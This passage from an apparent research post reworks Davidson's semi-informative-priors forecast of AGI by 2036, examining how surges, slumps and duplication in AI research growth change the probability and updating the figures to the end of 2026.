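This is correct when growth is steady, but not during a transition. Effective research grows at vg1 before the change and vg2 after it, so the halfway time becomes ln(1 + g2/g1)/(vg2). With v at 0.5, the lag in the 2012 example lasts about twelve years instead of six, and the permanent delay increases from about four years to eight.

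The table compares three growth histories. Each figure is the number of years a typical field with the same v would need to go through as many doublings as AI did in the seven years from the start of 2012.

| Growth in AI researchers | No duplication (v = 1) | Duplication (v = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 9% a year | 14.3 years | 14.3 years |
| Always 21% a year | 31.7 years | 31.7 years |
| 9% until 2012, then 21% | 19.4 years | 17.0 years |

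In the steady cases v cancels exactly, as Davidson says. In the last row it doesn't, and duplication removes about half of the extra research the surge would otherwise have brought. With the same adjustment to the NeurIPS series, the fifteen years from 2012 to 2026 are equivalent to 47 typical years instead of 58. The six years since 2020 change less, from 23 to 21. Duplication therefore weakens the effect of a recent surge but doesn't come close to eliminating it, at least when v is 0.5. As v approaches zero, the surge makes almost no difference for decades.

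A decline in researchers' average skill has a different effect. Average skill matters only if it changes, because a constant level affects r and R equally.

In the 2012 example, suppose that everyone hired beyond the old 9% trend is half as productive as the rest. Their 5,068 researcher-years of work by the start of 2019 then count as 2,534, and R doubles 1.03 times instead of 1.18. Some of the research missing in the first years of a surge may arrive later, as new doctoral students become experienced researchers. Until then, training them also takes up experienced researchers' time.

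As AI became more prestigious and better paid, it may instead have attracted abler people than before. Conference acceptance rates can't show whether this happened, because organisers decide how many papers to accept.

The typical growth rate of 4.3% already partly adjusts for skill, because Bloom and colleagues based it mainly on spending, so a researcher who earns twice as much counts twice as much. Conference attendance counts a first-year student and a laboratory's chief scientist equally. If the people who entered AI after 2012 were on average less skilled than those already there, comparing attendance growth with the 4.3% exaggerates how much faster AI research has grown than research in other fields.

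## What changing growth does to the probability of AGI, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Davidson put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 4% when he counted calendar years and 8% when he counted research. The second figure was higher because he assumed AI research was growing at 11% a year, much faster than the typical 4.3%. Changes in growth before 2021 make little difference to the 8%, because a field that has done more research without producing AGI has also failed more often. Changes after 2021 matter more. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the same method gives a probability for 2036 of 2.6% when counting years and roughly 3% to 7% when counting research.

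### The 2021 calculation in typical years

Davidson chose his yearly first-trial probability of 1/300 by looking at how often ambitious projects succeed, without considering how many people worked on them. To define trials by research instead of years, he needed a second first-trial probability, for a 1% increase in R. He derived it from the yearly figure rather than looking for data on how many researcher-years such projects took. He reasoned that switching from years to research should leave the forecast unchanged if AI research grew at a typical rate, and raise it if AI research grew faster.

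The calculation is easiest to follow in typical years. A typical year is the growth in R that a field expanding steadily at 4.3% a year achieves in one calendar year. When R grows from R₁ to R₂, the number of typical years is

ln(R₂/R₁)/ln(1.043).

At 11% growth, each calendar year counts as ln(1.11)/ln(1.043), or 2.48, typical years. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 become 159 typical years of failure, and the sixteen years to the end of 2036 become 40. With 299 virtual failures, the updating formula gives a probability of AGI of 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8.0%, compared with 4.2% when counting calendar years.

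Davidson repeated this for growth rates between 3% and 21%, the range his sources on AI suggested. Each rate stays constant from 1956 to 2036. Each column of the table uses a different first-trial probability per year.

| What the forecaster counts | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% |
| Research, growing at 3% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% | 11% |
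| Research, growing at 7% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11% | 14% |
| Research, growing at 11% | 3.3% | 7.9% | 13% | 16% |
| Research, growing at 16% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 15% | 17% |
| Research, growing at 21% | 5.3% | 11% | 16% | 17% |

In the 1/300 column, a sevenfold increase in growth, from 3% to 21%, raises the forecast only from 3.2% to 11%. Faster growth increases past failures and future trials by the same proportion, so the sixteen years after 2020 always contain a fifth of the trials between 1956 and 2036. No steady growth rate can therefore push the forecast above 20%, which is also what Laplace's rule gives. Optimists' forecasts are already close to that limit, so faster growth changes them least.

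Davidson took a central estimate of 8% from this table, with a low estimate of 2% (1/1000 with 7% growth) and a high estimate of 15% (1/100 with 16% growth).

The research count is more sensitive than the yearly count to how a forecaster treats failure, because it contains more failures. Davidson considered starting both counts in 2000, roughly when $1 billion first bought as much computing power as the human brain may use. With 1/300, this raises the yearly forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8%, but it raises the research forecast from 8% to 10% and the high estimate from 15% to 25%. Using half a virtual success, which makes each failure lower the estimate more, reduces the central research forecast to 5.8% and the high one to 8.8%.

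### How typical is 4.3%?

The 4.3% is the growth rate of American research as a whole, so AI research would have grown at that rate if it had kept a constant share of the total. Davidson calls any choice here somewhat arbitrary. A national average gives large fields more weight than small ones, and small fields may well grow faster. For example, a few big fields growing at 1% and many small ones growing at 8% could average 4.3%, even though most fields would be growing almost twice as fast.

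He therefore repeated the calculation with a benchmark of 8.6%, about the fastest growth Bloom and colleagues found in any single field. If AI research grows at 11%, the forecast is then 5.1%. (In his appendix, he mistakenly puts these results under the heading 4.3%.) Somebody who considered 11% normal for a young field would get 4.2% from both counts. The choice of benchmark can therefore eliminate the whole difference between the counts, and no fact about AI research determines what the benchmark should be.

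Davidson says the benchmark would ideally be the average growth of the projects he used to choose 1/300. Projects with ambitious goals may expand quickly, particularly once success looks likely. If those projects did, their record of success already reflects fast growth, and raising the forecast because AI is growing fast counts fast growth twice. Davidson says he tried not to build fast growth into the yearly figure, but he matched the counts at the national average growth rate, not at a measured rate for those projects. A benchmark between 4.3% and 8.6% seems fairer, and would have put the 2021 research forecast between 5% and 8%.

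### If growth sped up in 2020

Davidson compares a field that grows at 16% throughout with one that grew at 11% until 2020 and then at 16%. Because of the lag, the field that sped up goes through fewer trials after 2020, which lowers its forecast probability of AGI. But it had also done less research by 2020, and so had failed fewer times, which raises the probability.

Davidson says which effect wins in several cases without printing the sums. They come out as follows.

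| Growth in researchers | Typical years, 1956 to 2020 | Typical years, 2020 to 2036 | Forecast with 1/300 | Forecast with 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% throughout | 226 | 56 | 9.7% | 14.8% |
| 11%, then 16% | 159 | 49 | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 11%, then 16%, ignoring the lag | 159 | 56 | 11.0% | 18.0% |

The last row shows the effect of mistakenly assuming that R itself starts growing at 16% in 2020. The forecast would be more than a percentage point too high, or two points with 1/100.

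The odds of AGI by 2036 show why the effects cancel with a first-trial probability of 1/300 but not with 1/100. These odds are the number of future trials divided by the number of failures, virtual and real. If growth speeds up in 2020 instead of being fast all along, there are 13% fewer future trials, whatever the first-trial probability. With 1/300, there are 299 virtual failures, and total failures fall from 525 to 458, also about 13%. With 1/100, there are only 99 virtual failures, and total failures fall from 325 to 258, or 21%, so the odds rise. The effects cancel at a first-trial probability of about 1/280, very close to Davidson's central value.

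The lag matters more when growth is slower. If growth was 7% until 2020 and 11% afterwards, the forecast with a first-trial probability of 1/300 is 7.3%, compared with 8.0% for 11% throughout. Davidson advises choosing the growth rate one expects in the future and reading the forecast from the table of steady rates. That works well enough for changes of this size, given how much the forecast depends on the first-trial probability and the benchmark.

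### A winter followed by a surge

The same method works for any history of growth. In the next table, the number of researchers grows by 11% a year except where noted. In the slump, it falls by 5% a year for ten years. These are simple examples, not estimates of what happened in AI.

| Growth in researchers | Typical years, 1956 to 2020 | Typical years, 2020 to 2036 | Forecast with 1/300 | Forecast with 1/100 |
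|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slump | 159 | 40 | 8.0% | 13.3% |
| Slump from 1986 to 1996, then 11% | 125 | 37 | 8.0% | 14.1% |
| Same slump, then 18.4% until 2020 | 149 | 48 | 9.7% | 16.2% |
| Slump from 2020 to 2030 | 159 | 20 | 4.2% | 7.3% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, a slump in the 1980s and 1990s does not change a forecast made from 2020. By then the field has only 21% of the researchers it would otherwise have had, but it has also had far fewer failed trials, and R is growing almost as fast as it would have been without the slump.

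A surge after the slump raises the forecast. If the number of researchers grows by 18.4% a year from 1996, by 2020 it is back to what it would have been without the slump. Total past work is still about a third smaller, because the field spent many years with fewer people. The field has fewer past failures, and each new year of work is a larger share of that total, so both effects raise the forecast. In Davidson's example, the two effects worked against each other because the faster growth had only just begun.

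The slump that starts in 2020 halves the forecast because it removes half of the expected trials but none of the past failures. By coincidence, the result equals the yearly forecast, so a forecaster in 2021 who expected a severe winter could have counted calendar years and got the same answer. With 1/100, the research forecast falls below the yearly one, to 7.3% against 8.9%.

### Weighing one count against the other

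The two counts gave different probabilities of AGI in 1956, so its absence since then should favour the count that gave the lower one. With 1/300, the yearly count gave AGI an 18% chance of arriving by 2020. The research count, with 11% growth, gave it 35%. The probability of no AGI by 2020 was therefore 82% on the yearly count and 65% on the research count.

This is weak evidence. Davidson started with equal weight on each count and found that the weight on the research count falls only to 44%. The combined forecast for 2036 falls from 6.1% to 5.9%. If AI research had grown at 21%, the research count would have given AGI a higher probability, but its weight would still have been 38%.

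Waiting longer would not settle which count is right either. Under the yearly count, the probability of t years without AGI is 299/(299 + t). Under the research count, it is 299/(299 + 2.48t). The first probability can never be more than 2.48 times the second, so if growth stays at 11%, the research count always keeps at least 29% of the weight.

Davidson at first thought that forecasters could choose whether to update such weights, but he changed his mind after working through an example with a button. Under one theory, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and under the other, the button never makes one. Somebody who gives the theories equal weight, and never changes the weights, gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, which implies a 58% chance of hearing at least one sound in three presses. This contradicts their 50% credence that the button is silent forever, which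 leaves at most a 50% chance of ever hearing a sound.

Since the record doesn't show which count is better, the choice has to rest on other reasons. Davidson thought the research count deserved more weight because it used more information, but less because its reasoning was more speculative, and that these considerations roughly cancelled out. In his overall forecast, he gave 30% weight each to the yearly count, the research count and a count of increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI system, and 10% to AGI being impossible. After updating, this mix also gave a probability of about 8%.

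Abandoned projects provide a better argument for counting research rather than years. Hardly anyone now looks for a cheap way to turn lead into gold. Counting years still adds a new chance of success each year, while counting research adds almost none. Davidson uses cases like this to answer the objection that his method would assign too much probability to absurd events, since there is usually less research on them than there once was. The argument is weaker for AI, because serious work is going on and the two methods differ only in how much weight they give to its growth.

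### Objections to counting trials

Epoch AI lists among the method's main weaknesses that it assumes a constant chance of success per trial. AGI presumably requires many steps that build on each other, so it could hardly have arrived in the field's first few years. Davidson discusses this objection at length in his reply to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two of the study's academic reviewers, and answers it more briefly in the study itself.

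One of his suggestions is to start counting later, for example in 1966 if the first ten years had no chance of success. He admits that this isn't fully satisfactory, because the real chance would have risen gradually. His model of several independent achievements handles this better. If the chance of AGI in the first hundred years stays at 25%, the yearly forecast for 2036 is 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The forecast rises with the number of achievements because the model shifts probability from the earliest years to later ones.

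When research grows at 11%, the version with two achievements raises the research forecast from 8.0% to 10.5%, which is still about twice the yearly forecast. The objection therefore affects the level of both forecasts much more than the difference between them.

The model's probability stays this high only because it treats the number of missing achievements as unknown. If three independent achievements were known to be missing in 2020, and Laplace's rule gave each a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of all three would be 0.8%. Independence is a very strong assumption, however. It implies that even if researchers had already completed 997 other requirements, their success would not raise the probability of completing the last three.

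Davidson's most general reply is that the method doesn't need the trials. With one virtual success, it gives a probability of 299/(299 + x) that AGI will take more than x typical years of research. One can judge that curve directly, without imagining any trials. He expects that any other reasonable curve reflecting the same views about the difficulty of AGI, the failures so far and future growth would change the forecast by less than a factor of two. He doesn't prove this, but it is plausible for somebody who knows nothing about the state of AI.

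A harder objection to answer is that growth in the number of researchers is itself evidence of progress. Davidson acknowledges that none of his research counts takes this into account.

The omission could matter as much as the choice of count. Suppose a surge in hiring is twice as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as it is otherwise. Seeing a surge then doubles the odds, which raises a forecast of 8% to 15%. If the surge is only 1.2 times as likely, the forecast rises to 9.4%. Money and fashion can attract researchers as well as progress can, and AI's history suggests the lower ratio. Attendance at AAAI's conferences grew rapidly in the 1980s, and a bust followed.

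A forecaster who knows what AI systems can do shouldn't make this adjustment. Growth would be evidence because it is a sign of progress, which this forecaster can see directly. The objection therefore applies mainly to Davidson's imaginary forecaster, who knows how many researchers there are but not what they have built.

### The forecast at the end of 2026

The 2021 forecasts are out of date, since six of their sixteen years have passed. Davidson offered an early correction for people who could already rule out AGI before 2026, which reduced his overall probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

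Redoing the calculation for the end of 2026 requires assuming that nobody has built AGI yet. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Benjamin Todd's article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, supports this assumption. In the October 2026 update, Todd writes that AI still can't do most jobs because it is unreliable and is worse at messy projects that need a lot of context.

The yearly count then has 70 failures and ten years to go, which gives 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%.

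The research count needs an estimate of R's growth over the whole seventy years. R doubled 8.7 times in the thirty years to 1986 if research grew at a continuous rate of 20% a year (about 22% in annual terms), roughly in line with society membership and conference attendance. The most believable estimate for 1986 to 2011 was 2.8 doublings. Publications and conference attendance imply between 1.8 and 3.5 more by the end of 2026. Each doubling counts as 16.5 typical years. The table shows the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 for four assumptions about the next ten years, all with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

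| Proxy since 2012 | Typical years, 1956 to 2026 | No growth in researchers | 4.3% growth | 11% growth | 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 219 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Large conferences to 2019, then NeurIPS | 231 | 3.8% | 4.4% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| NeurIPS attendance throughout | 247 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 5.9% | 7.4% |

The research count gives at least as high a forecast as the yearly count in every case, even if the number of researchers stops growing immediately. This is because research in 2026 is a large share of all past research, about 8% measured by publications and 17% measured by NeurIPS. Another ten years at the same level would still increase R by 78% to 172%, compared with 52% for a typical field.

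The estimate for the early decades is the roughest part of this calculation, but it has little effect on the forecasts. Using Davidson's 159 typical years for the period to 2020 would raise them by about a tenth. The benchmark for typical growth matters more, because if it is 8.6%, the 5.5% in the middle row falls to 3.6%.

These forecasts are lower than the 2021 forecast of 8% mainly because less time remains before 2036. The six extra years without AGI account for little of the drop. With steady growth of 11%, the chance of AGI in the sixteen years after 2026 is 7.7%, compared with 8.0% for the sixteen years after 2020.

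### What a slowdown around 2030 would do

Forecasters now focus more on growth in computing power than on growth in the number of researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes one model that combines trends in AI investment, hardware prices and software efficiency to estimate when developers could afford enough computing power for AI with transformative effects. The model's median estimate is about 2033.

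The review largely assumes that investment will keep growing, though at varying rates. It lists several plausible causes of another AI winter, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash, but doesn't analyze that scenario in detail. This omission is important for a forecast based on research effort, because a slump in the coming years reduces the probability of AGI far more than a past slump does.

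Todd argues that AGI is most likely to arrive while the computing power and labour devoted to AI are growing fastest, whereas many people assume it is about as likely in one five-year period as in the next. He also argues that neither input can keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030. If AI can't yet contribute substantially to AI research by about 2028 to 2032, he expects the yearly chance of reaching that point to fall considerably.

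Todd writes that the total computing power available for AI now triples each year. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity, so their growth will soon depend on building new factories. The machines those factories need come from a single company, ASML. Todd thinks chip production could grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With better chips, computing power would then grow by about 50% a year.

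Todd's other limit is the supply of researchers. As in Jones's model, steady progress needs an exponentially growing workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and Todd expects such growth to slow in the early 2030s as the pool of talented people runs out. If growth in both computing power and the workforce slows dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

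The per-doubling count can represent this argument, but the per-year count can't, because it gives each year nearly the same chance of AGI whatever happens to research. Suppose the number of researchers follows the middle row of the table until 2026 and then grows by 20% a year until 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived before 2030, the chance of it arriving that year is 0.73% on the per-doubling count. If growth continues at 20%, the chance in 2036 is 0.74%. If the number of researchers instead stays at its 2030 level, the chance drops to 0.62% in 2031 and 0.35% in 2036. On the per-year count, the chance is 0.27% in 2030 and 0.26% in 2036 in either case.

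Todd is right that slower hiring lowers the yearly chance of AGI, but under this count the fall takes years. In Davidson's third count, each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to train a system is a trial, so slower growth in that amount would take effect at once. If it went from tripling each year to growing by 50% a year, the number of trials per year would fall by almost two thirds.

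The evidence on the workforce is weaker than the evidence on chips. OpenAI employs many people who don't do research. Todd also says that the number of machine-learning papers doubles about every two years, but this figure comes from a 2022 study. Stanford HAI's count of AI publications grew by only 8.8% a year up to 2024, a doubling about every eight years. If this broader count is a better guide, research has been growing more slowly than he supposes, and its growth has less room to fall.

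His own probabilities are much higher than any in the table. He gives about 40% to transformative AI arriving within the next few years and another 30% to it arriving after that but before 2036. He bases these figures on what AI systems can already do and how quickly they are improving. Davidson deliberately left both out of his method, so the two sets of probabilities aren't competing answers to the same question.

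AI systems that do research could prevent the slowdown. Todd cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI tools have already made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive, and a projection that this multiple will reach twenty by 2028. Programming is only part of research, so the effect on total research must be smaller. If AI nevertheless doubled the effective research done in each of the ten years after 2026, the 5.5% forecast for 2036 would rise to 7.6%. If it multiplied each year's research by twenty, the forecast would rise to 15%.
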